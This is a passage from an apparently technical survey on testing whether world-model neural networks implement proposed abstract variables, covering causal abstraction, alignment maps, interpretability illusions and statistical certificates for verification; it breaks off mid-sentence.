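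Interventions on such networks are recent and mostly modest. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies IRIS, a world model for Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. The number of possible images is therefore finite, but it is 512^16, or about 2 × 10^43. In the game Breakout, a linear probe explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and over 99% for the paddle's. The paddle result is trivial in the sense above, because a linear probe does as well on the raw pixels.

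Zhang then pushed the activations along the direction each probe had found. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence, since a larger push in almost any direction is likely to cause a larger change. The experiment tests one variable at one moment, has no random direction for comparison, and measures how much the prediction changes rather than whether the ball appears in the right place.

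Video models raise a different difficulty, because a single variable can be spread over many dimensions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used simple clips of a moving ball to study the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two large networks trained on video. They tried to change the network's representation of the ball's direction of motion. Editing the activations along a single probe direction left the decoded angle more than 80° from the target, when a random angle would be 90° away on average. Editing along all the probe directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. The ball's direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions in the middle of the network and up to 80 near its output.

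An engineer who looks for "the ball is moving towards the wall" in a few dimensions may edit one copy of that information and leave dozens of others unchanged. She may also be looking for the wrong variables. Joseph and colleagues found that these networks represent motion as speed and direction rather than as horizontal and vertical velocity. They also found that the part of the activations that encodes direction overlaps little with the part that separates physically possible videos from impossible ones, so a variable she validates on one task may be the wrong one for another.

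The half-degree error is less impressive than it looks, because success was again measured by the decoded direction. Joseph and colleagues edited the encoder but did not run the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts future frames, so their experiment tests a variable at one moment and does not test any transition.

### One edit followed by twelve steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, go further by letting the network run on after the edit. Their recurrent network carries 192 numbers from step to step and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide with each other in a walled arena. They proceed as follows:

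1. They take a run and make a copy in which one disc's velocity suddenly changes along one axis. The network processes both, and they record the difference between its two hidden states.
2. From 1,024 such differences, they find the few directions in the 192-dimensional space that account for most of the variation.
3. They fit a linear formula that converts a requested change of velocity, together with the discs' current positions and velocities, into an edit along those directions.
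4. On a new run, they apply the edit once and let the network predict 12 steps from its own output. They compare the result with a simulator in which the disc's velocity really did change.

One or two directions were too few, but four were enough. On three newly trained networks, 87%, 100% and 71% of edits met all the criteria in runs without a collision, and 91%, 92% and 97% did in runs with one. Two of the three networks met the standard set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed on all three. Edits that changed both components of a disc's velocity also worked about 90% of the time, although the formula was fitted only to changes to one component.

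This is the best evidence so far that an edit to a world model's state can carry through its own predictions. For a model checker, though, it matters more that most of the edit's effect left the four edited directions after one step. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to the network's step and found that only about 2–3% of the effect stayed within those directions, while the rest spread through the other 188. Editing the four numbers is therefore a good way to put information into the network, but those numbers alone don't determine the next state.

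Some of this was predictable from the physics. When two discs can collide, their next velocities depend on their positions, so a summary containing only velocities cannot satisfy the one-step equation. The abstract state would also need positions, but the method failed for them. Liu and Chen shifted a disc's position by up to 0.2 units, and the edited runs passed the basic accuracy test on every network, but so did control runs with no edit or a random edit. The shifts were evidently too small for that test to distinguish a correct edit from no edit.

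Two other features of the design limit what an engineer can conclude from the experiment. The networks were trained on runs with sudden changes of velocity, which an ordinary world model's training data might not include. Every action in the tests was zero, so they do not show whether the edited state responds correctly to a command such as "brake".

### Testing the transition with actions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do test transitions under actions, although they change the inputs and leave the activations alone. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), they ask whether two routes to the next latent state agree. One lets the environment take a step and then encodes the new observation. The other encodes the present observation and lets the network predict the step:

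r(F(s, a)) = f(r(s), a)

Here s is the environment's true state, F is its true step, r converts a true state into a latent one, and f is the network's step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if this holds for every state and action, and if r never maps two different true states to the same latent one. They note the resemblance to causal abstraction, which allows such mappings.

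To measure how closely a network meets the first condition, they give it the start of a run and a list of actions, let it predict the latent states on its own, and calculate the percentage of the variation in the real latent states that its predictions explain. They tested DreamerV3 and two other latent world models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

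When the networks received the true positions and velocities, the CartPole scores after 30 steps were 82% for DreamerV3, 83% for TD-MPC2 and 99.9% for LeWM. With images as input, they scored much lower. TD-MPC2 scored 30% after ten steps, yet it still controlled the cart well. So a network can get a high reward with a poor model of what its actions do, perhaps because its policy makes up for the errors.

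Part of the trouble is that a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start raised its ten-step score to 81%. But LeWM also struggled when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave it the full state in scrambled form. They passed the five numbers that describe CartPole through layers of a reversible function, so no information was lost. LeWM still solved the task with one layer but failed with two.

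They conclude that none of the networks solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That seems too strong for LeWM with the true state as input, which scored 99.9% and solved CartPole. But that network's input is five meaningful numbers, so it needs abstract variables less than the others do.

These scores measure how closely the network matches the environment, not how closely the small model matches the network. A poor score does not rule out a good abstraction, because the errors may lie in details that the abstract state leaves out. For example, "the pole has fallen" may still be right when the predicted pole angle is a few degrees off. Because the score is an average, a good one can hide large errors in some states. In CartPole the errors were largest at high speeds, where a safety proof is most likely to need accuracy.

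### The missing experiment

Other work has intervened on networks that choose actions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), for example, swaps internal representations between runs of a robot's control network and measures how far the planned movement shifts. Such a network does not predict how the environment will respond, so it lacks the transitions a model checker needs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) leaves to future research whether world models learn how the world responds to interventions or only what usually comes next. Its proposed tests include changing hidden states and actions.

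An engineer could already run a direct test on a network like DreamerV3. She would use distributed alignment search to find her abstract variables in the latent state, and swap one of them between two runs. She would then give the network and the small model the same action, and read the network's next abstract state with the same state map. The score would be the share of combinations of base, source and action for which

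τ(f(x̃, a)) = g(s̃, a)

where x̃ is the edited latent state and s̃ is the abstract state it should now represent. Because DreamerV3 samples part of its state at random, she would have to repeat each step many times and compare probabilities.

She should also run the network for several steps from its own predictions, without encoding a new image, to catch faults like the one in the network that stored the cart's gap twice. She should choose variables that can predict one another's next values, which for Liu and Chen's discs means including position and velocity together from the start.

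## Whether a high score shows that the network uses the proposed variables

Suppose the engineer runs that test on a world model, and the network's next abstract state matches her small model's 99% of the time. Whether this shows that the network uses her variables to make its predictions depends partly on how much freedom she had in choosing the alignment map. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits much more complicated maps.

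If alignment maps may be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses the proposed variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under five fairly mild assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some such map gives an IIA of 100%.

### How a map can fit any algorithm

The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Suppose it computes b + c first and then adds a, but we test the wrong hypothesis that it computes S = a + b first. When one location held b + c, this hypothesis scored 6.7%. An unrestricted map can raise the score to 100% if every input produces different activations at the chosen layer.

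The map gives each of the 1,000 inputs a serial number formed from its digits, so (1, 2, 3) is number 123. It converts the activations for that input into a new vector whose coordinates are all 123. We then say that the first coordinate stores S. In a sense it does, because we can compute S = 1 + 2 = 3 from the number 123.

Now we swap in the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 9). The new vector starts with 459 and continues with 123. No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that make the network output 12. If we do the same for every other mixture, every swap succeeds. But the swaps succeed almost entirely because we calculated what the hypothesis predicts and built the map to return activations that produce it.

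Each of the five assumptions has a job in this construction:

1. The inputs are countable, so each can have a serial number. This is true of text and digital images.
2. No two inputs give the same activations at any layer. Otherwise they would have to share a number.
3. At every layer, some activations produce each possible answer by a clear margin. Nearby activations then produce it too, so there are always enough for every mixture to have its own.
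4. The network has enough units, in the right order, for each of the algorithm's variables, and at least one to spare in every layer. The spare coordinate records the base input.
5. The network solves the task. If we swap an input with itself, the vector is still all 123s and the network gives its ordinary output, which has to be right.

The full proof builds the map one layer at a time, so it covers algorithms with variables at several layers. Sutter and colleagues also show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore the finite precision of computers. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

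The fifth assumption has little effect on the score. Only 1,000 of the million ordered pairs of inputs to the adder contain the same input twice. A network that got every sum wrong, but could produce every answer from some set of activations, would still score 99.9% with a map like this one.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They used reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated maps and are easy to invert.

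Their first task was the matching task from the original DAS experiments, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. The IIA again fell sharply in the third layer with a rotation, but it was close to perfect in all three layers with the flexible map. The fall therefore shows only that a rotation could no longer isolate the variables. The flexible map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

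The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. Each sentence introduces two people and describes one giving something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible map scored 100% on untrained models of every size. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% on the largest model from the start of training, although that model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 steps.

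Sutter and colleagues did find one hypothesis that scored only about 50%, which is chance level, with every kind of map. It was an algorithm for the matching task that copies the first object and works out everything else in one step. When they trained the flexible map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps, apparently by memorising them. With 1.28 million swaps, apparently too many to memorise, it never scored above 55%, even on its own training data.

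### Three replies

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, a high score is little evidence that the network uses the proposed variables. They can respond in at least three ways, each of which depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

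The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the serial-number trick, because a rotation determines every swapped vector by one fixed rule, so the experimenter cannot pick a convenient vector for each mixture. Using only linear maps assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations. Some evidence supports this. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress on the task, while the flexible map's score did not. Geiger, Harding and Icard say in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

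They do cite a smaller network that violates the linear assumption. It was trained to repeat sequences of symbols, and it stores each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. That network is recurrent, as many world models are, so the linear assumption may be less likely to hold for world models than for language models.

Requiring the map to be linear doesn't restrict it very much either. A rotation of the 4,096 activations in Alpaca, the language model from the earlier price-comparison experiment, has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's score was higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

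A second reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new names, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model and still scored 100% on the trained one. This is useful because an ordinary test on held-out sentences had not distinguished the two models. The test rests on the assumption that a network which really uses a variable will store it in the same way for new inputs. The experimenter must also know which changes should make no difference. Changing the names is an obvious choice for this task, but it is less clear what to change when testing a world model.

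The third reply concerns which operations on a network may count as evidence. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the matching task that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. An invertible map can still represent this circuit as one that compares each pair separately and then combines the two results. But to set "the first pair matches" to true, the experimenter must both overwrite a value and replace the function that computes the answer with one that looks only at the second pair. That amounts to rewiring the circuit, and a critic could reject it as evidence about the original.

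Such a critic needs an independent account of which parts of a network carry its information. Geiger and colleagues discuss this option but don't rely on it. They are willing to say that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, because even the odd operations give the experimenter perfect control in the terms of the high-level algorithm. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle against loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation.

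For Geiger and colleagues, an implementation is a good explanation only if it also helps to predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares shapes and facial expressions by checking whether each pair matches, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. This requirement is close to the second reply. Geiger and colleagues also play down the theorem by writing that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but that is true of only one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried.

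### Many explanations that fit equally well

Ambiguity can arise even without complicated maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough for a computer to search for every explanation of a given kind. One has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined in many ways to compute this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check for each of the two acceptable cases separately.

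A test of only two candidate algorithms found 159 ways of locating them in the network with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. A separate search for parts of the network that could compute the answer alone found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

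These networks are tiny and their tasks are very easy, so the counts are weak evidence about a large world model. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so a world model may have fewer too, because it has to predict many things at once. But its size also gives an experimenter far more places to look for an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that, in general, the chance of finding a spurious explanation increases with the size and complexity of the set of hypotheses.

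### Dormant pathways and unnatural activations

A swap can also mislead when the map is linear and the output changes exactly as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the swap may work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

A made-up network for the cart shows how this can happen. Unit h₁ stores the gap to the wall, h₂ holds a copy of it, and h₃ is 0 on every input. When the cart brakes, the network predicts a gap of

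h₁ + 2h₃

The copy therefore has no effect, and h₃ could affect the prediction but never does in ordinary runs. Suppose an experimenter tests the direction halfway between h₂ and h₃. She takes the value along this direction from a run with a gap of 1 and puts it into a run with a gap of 3, which changes (h₂, h₃) from (3, 0) to (2, −1). The network now predicts 3 − 2 = 1, as it would if the gap were 1. This works for every pair of gaps, so the IIA is 100%. But h₁, the only unit that affects the prediction in ordinary runs, still holds 3.

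Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace swap needs further evidence to back it up, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up swapping subspaces. Wu, Geiger and others, who had helped to develop DAS, replied. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they argued in part that the method still lets researchers predict and control what the network does. Sutter and colleagues add that Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions partly to how the critics evaluated the method, and said that the illusions depend on the definition of causality.

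The reply is reasonable if the aim is to steer a network, but it helps a verifier much less. The successful swaps all depend on values of h₃ that the network never produces by itself, so they are poor evidence about the states it does reach.

The serial-number map is an extreme case of the same weakness, since 99.9% of its swaps put the adder into a state that no input produces. Unnatural activations can make an IIA score too high, but they can also make it too low, as with the earlier swap that combined a tiny gap with a high speed.

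The engineer could check for this by measuring how far each swapped vector is from the nearest vector that the network produces without a swap, and reporting the IIA separately for those that are close. In the made-up network, inspecting h₃ would be enough to reveal the problem. The check is harder with thousands of dimensions, because even two vectors from ordinary runs may be far apart. For a world model, she should also count a state as natural if the network reaches it by running on its own predictions, even if no picture produces it.

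### What a verifier needs from the variables

None of these papers discusses model checking, where an abstraction can be sound without using the network's own variables. If two different sets of variables both give sound abstractions, an engineer verifying the network can use either. If one abstraction proves a property and the other raises an alarm, the results don't contradict each other, because a sound abstraction can raise false alarms but can't prove a false property. She can also combine the two, since the network can only reach states that both allow. For her purposes, each of the 159 perfect matches is a candidate to try.

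But she still has to prove the transitions, and the theorem about alignment maps does not help with that, because it covers only the answers a network gives after swaps between a countable set of inputs. A map built from serial numbers is arbitrary at all other states, including those a world model reaches on its own at the second or third step.

If the state map may be arbitrarily complicated, model checking can become trivial too. Suppose a cart that hits the wall stays there. The engineer could use two abstract states, "doomed" for every activation vector from which the network eventually predicts a collision and "safe" for all the others. Each state leads only to itself, so this is an exact abstraction, and the model checker finishes immediately. But to apply the state map to the starting vector, she must work out whether the network eventually predicts a collision from it, which is the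 question she wanted the model checker to answer.

A learned map has the same problem to a lesser degree. To prove that an arrow is unnecessary, the engineer has to know where the state map sends every possible next vector, so her proof must cover the map as well as the network. In Sutter and colleagues' matching experiment, the network had three layers and the flexible map had ten, whereas a rotation adds only one matrix multiplication. For an engineer, the simpler proof is a better reason to prefer linear maps than the hope that networks store everything linearly.

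If the map agrees with the network only on the data used to fit it, a proper proof will require extra transitions, which reveals the problem. Including only the transitions seen in the data is riskier with a flexible map, because it can more easily fit those data perfectly while missing a transition elsewhere.

In the network with the dormant pathway, the misleading direction gives the correct gap in every ordinary state, because h₂ equals the gap and h₃ is 0. But as a state map it would also assign a gap of 1 to a vector with h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, from which the network predicts a gap of 3. The engineer can leave out the arrow from 1 to 3 only if she proves that the network never reaches such a vector. If she can prove that h₂ always equals h₁ and that h₃ is always 0, the direction is a good state map, even though it misleads anyone who wants to know how the network works.

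She has less freedom with the variable that defines the accident. If a fitted map labels some collisions as "near", the model checker may correctly prove that the network never enters "collided" even though the network still predicts crashes. It would be safer to define "collided" directly from the gap that the network predicts, and to use fitted variables only for the other distinctions she needs.

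## Statistical certificates for interventional claims

Once the engineer has chosen her state map, she can swap activations and count mismatches. A few thousand swaps give her an estimated IIA score, and she will want to know how far to trust it. Several recent methods provide guarantees for such scores, but they differ most in what the guarantee covers.

### Checking the score while the tests run

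Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, begins by making the researcher declare what she is estimating. She chooses a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Z between 0 and 1 for how badly the small model and the network disagree on one test. Then

R = the average of Z over inputs drawn from D and interventions drawn from Π

and the fidelity is F = 1 − R. If Z is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, F is the IIA.

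Ordinary confidence intervals require the engineer to fix the number of tests in advance, but researchers usually watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Suppose she wants to show with 95% confidence that a network's error rate is below 10%. As before, 29 tests without a failure are enough. She could instead plan 46 tests and allow one failure, or 61 and allow two. Each plan is valid on its own, but if she starts with 29 tests, extends to 46 if any fail, and extends to 61 if more than one has failed, she will wrongly pass a network with a 10% error rate 9% of the time. If she is willing to keep extending the series without limit, she will eventually pass it.

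A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a list of intervals, one for each possible number of tests, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value at once. The engineer can check the interval after every test and stop whenever she likes, because the guarantee covers whichever interval she stops at.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The first gets 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on. This is valid but wasteful, because certifying a fidelity of 0.90 takes 889 tests even if every test succeeds.

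Asiaee's better construction treats the tests as a series of bets. The engineer starts with £1 and, before each test, bets that the small model and the network will match, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly 10%. With the largest bet the method allows, a match multiplies her money by 1.05 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.55. At an error rate of 10% she would break even on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If her money reaches £20, she can reject an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

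In general, her money after n tests is the product, over t from 1 to n, of

1 + λₜ(Zₜ − m)

where m is the error rate she wants to rule out and λₜ is the bet, which she must choose before she sees Zₜ. In the example, m is 0.1 and λₜ is −0.5. The confidence interval after n tests contains every m that she has not yet ruled out.

Sixty-two matches in a row turn £1 into just over £20. The program starts with smaller bets, so a flawless model needs 64 tests. A plan fixed in advance would need 29, so she needs 35 extra tests to be free to stop at any time. The earlier horizon of 1,000 steps required an error rate of 0.0000054. Certifying that rate would take about 1.1 million failure-free tests by betting, and about a trillion by dividing up the 5%.

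### The declared distribution

Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its hidden layer has 512 units, and each reduced model keeps 64, 128 or 256 of them. In each test, Asiaee draws two images and replaces each kept unit's value on the first, with probability p, by its value on the second. Asiaee makes the same replacements in the network and the reduced model, and the test succeeds if both then predict the same digit.

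With p = 0.5, so that about half of the kept units change, no reduced model came near a fidelity of 0.90. The best, which kept the 256 units whose activations vary most from image to image, scored 0.689. With p = 0.1, the model built in the same way scored 0.990, and betting certified it above 0.90 after 64 tests. That is the fewest tests the method allows, so evidently none of them failed. The simpler construction needed 1,141 tests.

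The values 0.689 and 0.990 are compatible because they apply to different distributions of interventions. The guarantee holds only for the declared distribution, so a reader who remembers "certified above 0.90" but forgets "with a tenth of the units swapped" will expect far too much of the reduced model. The measured fidelity can also depend on how mismatches are scored. In another test with half the units swapped, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 when comparing the chosen digits and 0.578 when comparing the predicted probabilities, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

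Neither value of p suits a model checker well, because these swaps mix the units of two images at random. The engineer would do better to declare a Π that samples the states her policies will visit.

She may also want to run more tests where she expects failures, for example at high speeds. The method lets her draw some of her tests from a distribution she chooses. It then weights each test by the probability of that intervention under Π divided by its probability under the combined sampling distribution, so the weighted average still estimates fidelity under Π. If she draws 30% of her tests from her chosen distribution and 70% from Π, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single test can dominate the result.

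In Asiaee's experiments, sampling that learned from past failures needed more tests than plain random sampling. It took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling, to show that a poor model's fidelity was below 0.70. To certify a model just above the 0.90 threshold, the medians were 3,800 and 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs, and a network with rarer failures might give a different result. Targeted tests are also useful because each failure shows the engineer a transition that her small model lacks.

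An engineer who tries many state maps and reports the best can again divide the 5% among the maps. With 100 maps, her money must reach £2,000 instead of £20, which takes 156 matches in a row at the largest bet instead of 62. That is a modest amount of extra testing, and this correction would have made the best-of-many scores reported for Alpaca and BERT easier to interpret.

Testing of this kind can't show that the small model is the right account of the network, however many tests are run. Asiaee also certified claims about circuits, the parts of GPT-2 small that it uses to identify who received an object. Asiaee ran the network on a corrupted sentence, restored the activations of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) to their values on the original sentence, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. Five circuits with between 3 and 13 heads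 all recovered 96% or 97% on average, and betting certified each of them above 90% within 118 tests. The certificates therefore don't help to choose between the circuits. Asiaee accepts this, and describes the method as a way to estimate a causal quantity, not to determine whether an abstraction captures the causal structure.

### Margins and decision boundaries

Counting matches ignores how strongly the network favors one class over another, which *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) takes into account. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose the network gives "near" a score of 3 and "collided" a score of 1, a margin of 2. If each of the small model's scores is within 0.9 of the network's, then "near" gets at least 2.1 and "collided" at most 1.9,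 so the small model makes the same choice.

More generally, the small model can disagree with the network only if the margin is at most 2ε or some score is off by more than ε. It follows that

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D₂/ε²

Here M(2ε) is the share of swaps on which the network's margin is at most 2ε, and D₂ is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores. The last term comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is small. The bound holds for every ε, so the engineer can pick the value that makes it tightest. If the margin is never below γ, the bound becomes 1 − 4D₂/γ². With a margin of at least 2 and a D₂ of 0.01, the IIA is at least 99%.

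The certificate fails near decision boundaries, where the margin shrinks to zero and a tiny difference in the scores can change the choice. Such cases may be rare for a classifier, but a policy can make them common. For example, a robot told to park as close to a shelf as possible will spend much of its time on the boundary between "near" and "collided".

This bound is an average like the others, and D₂ itself has to be estimated from a sample. But the same reasoning would also work for single states. If the engineer could prove that no score is off by more than ε, she could trust the small model wherever the margin exceeds 2ε and draw arrows to both abstract states elsewhere. The result would be sound. That proof would need a bound on the error at every point of a region, which takes a different kind of method.

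The reduced models in this work keep some of a layer's units and replace the others with constants or with simple functions of the kept ones. The state map just reads off the kept units. Nobody fits an alignment map, so the scores are safe from the serial-number trick. They are also fairly low. With half of the kept units swapped, the best method gave these results for two image classifiers:

| Share of units kept | IIA, small network with 10 classes | IIA, larger network with 100 classes |
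|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.628 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.369 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.159 |

Even these reductions are much too small for model checking. The layer in the larger network has 64 units, so keeping half leaves 32 real numbers. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 10^32 cells, the same number that made direct search infeasible.

Asiaee also found that choosing variables by their variance can give different results for networks that compute the same function. In a common type of network, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights quadruples the unit's variance but doesn't change the function. When Asiaee randomly rescaled the units in this way, by factors between 0.01 and 100, the half with the highest variance overlapped with the original choice about as much as a random half would. A criterion that multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing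 weights picked the same units every time. The units in the best reduced model of the MNIST network were chosen by variance, so they might have been different if the network had computed the same function with different weights.

### Eliminating candidate models

A safety proof needs a statement about every case, and averages don't supply one. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, offer a guarantee that covers every intervention in a given set, on one condition. Their method, Interventional Separation Selection, works like a game of twenty questions:

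1. The auditor starts with all the candidate models that fit what she has observed of the network.
2. She looks for an allowed intervention on which two of the remaining candidates predict different outcomes, taking the cheapest first. The cost measures how far the intervention departs from the observed case, and an intervention is allowed if its cost is at most R.
3. She carries out the intervention on the network and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong outcome.
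4. She stops when no allowed intervention separates the candidates that remain.

This assumes that one of the original candidates is correct. She never discards that candidate, because it always predicts the right outcome. The candidates left at the end, including the correct one, make the same prediction for every allowed intervention, so those predictions are all correct. She doesn't have to know which candidate is the correct one, and if the network's outputs are exact, no probability is involved.

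Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. If the first digit is small (below 5), it points to the second digit, and otherwise it points to the third. The network must classify the digit pointed to as large or small. In the images that the auditor observes, large digits are always reddish and small ones greenish, so she can't tell whether a network uses a digit's shape or its colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but gave the wrong answer on 26% of images in which someone had changed one digit or its colour.

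The 18 audited networks have a convenient design in which a single unit represents each digit's appearance. The candidates differ in how that unit's value depends on shape and colour. Because colour is continuous, there are infinitely many candidates, so the auditor cannot list them. Instead, an optimisation program computes the largest and smallest outputs that any remaining candidate predicts for an intervention. If these differ by more than 0.05, the intervention is worth trying. The resulting certificate guarantees agreement to within 0.05.

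When the auditor could only edit the image and R was 0.5, the method needed 13.6 interventions per image on average for the 15 networks that the candidates could describe. The auditor could choose from about 210 interventions for each image, few enough that Khanzadeh and colleagues checked every certificate by trying them all. The correct model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate, including runs that chose their interventions in other ways. For the other 4%, about one certificate in eight was wrong.

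The choice of candidates reduces the number of interventions from 210 to 13.6. If a digit's reported size depends only on that digit's own shape and colour under every candidate, then one test settles many others. An auditor who assumed nothing would have to include every possible pattern of outcomes among her candidates. Any untried intervention would then separate some of them, so she would have to try all 210.

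Each certificate also covers only one observed image and the allowed changes to it. A certificate for a world model would cover one activation vector and small changes to it, but a world model can reach a vast number of vectors. The method also needs a finite list of interventions, which Khanzadeh and colleagues obtained by restricting colours to eleven values. They note that a network without one unit per digit would first need a learned alignment map.

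### When every candidate makes the same mistake

The condition fails in three of the 18 networks. Each has the usual unit that encodes the size of the first digit, but the choice between the second and third digits depends on a separate part of the network that bypasses this unit. Overwriting the unit therefore has no effect on the output, although every candidate model predicts that it does.

This does no harm as long as the auditor only edits images. The unit and the bypass respond to the first digit's colour in the same way on the observed images, and every certificate was correct. But when she could also overwrite the unit, with R = 1, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate. The procedure gave no warning because it selects interventions on which the candidates disagree. They all agree about what the unit does, so the false claim is never tested.

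An auditor can expose void certificates by also trying some interventions that the procedure would skip as uninformative. Twenty such interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the void certificates. Choosing all the interventions at random from the start did better, refuting the whole set of candidates in 97% of runs. For the 15 ordinary networks, though, random choice used almost 50 times the total resources of the targeted method when the auditor had the same powers.

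How many random checks are enough depends on how often the candidates are wrong. To catch a set of candidates that all err on a share ρ of the allowed interventions, with probability 1 − β, she needs about

ln(1/β)/ρ

checks. Twenty checks will catch an error rate of 6% about 70% of the time, but an error rate of 1% only 18% of the time. This is the same formula as for failure-free tests, so an engineer who worries about very rare errors ends up needing as many tests as if she had never used the candidates at all.

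This mistake is easy to make with a world model. In the made-up cart network with a dormant pathway, the unit h₂ holds a copy of the gap that has no effect on the prediction. An engineer might consider a hundred rules for how the next gap depends on h₂ and the action, and eliminate 99 of them using pictures of the cart. If no test overwrites h₂, she will never find out that the remaining rule is also wrong. I would therefore make the random checks compulsory.

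### Checking states as well as outputs

All of these methods compare outputs, but a model checker searches states, and a small model can give the right outputs while passing through the wrong states. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object to IIA because it doesn't directly test whether the internal states correspond. They propose axioms modelled on abstract interpretation in program analysis.

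They divide the network into consecutive parts and the proposed interpretation into the same number of steps. Two kinds of function connect them. An abstraction function α turns activations into an abstract state, as a state map does. A concretization function γ goes the other way and supplies typical activations for an abstract state, so that the rest of the network can run on them. Four axioms then require agreement with probability at least 1 − ε over a distribution of inputs:

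| | One step of the interpretation | All steps from the input onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract states agree | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Network's final output stays the same | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Component equivalence is close to what a model checker needs. If z is the vector of activations entering part i of the network, tᵢ is that part and hᵢ is the matching step of the interpretation, it requires

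αᵢ(tᵢ(z)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(z))

This condition is the one-step equation with layers in place of time steps, except that it may fail on a fraction ε of inputs. Prefix equivalence corresponds to running the small model for several steps and comparing the final states. Palumbo and colleagues require both conditions because small errors in single steps can compound.

Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a 2-SAT formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or". The network is right 99.76% of the time. According to the interpretation, its first block reads the formula as a list of clauses, 34 hidden neurons in the second block respond to different assignments among the 32 possible, and the network answers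 "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of the neurons. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The other account uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active, as sometimes happens in the network. The figures are upper limits on the error rate with 95% confidence:

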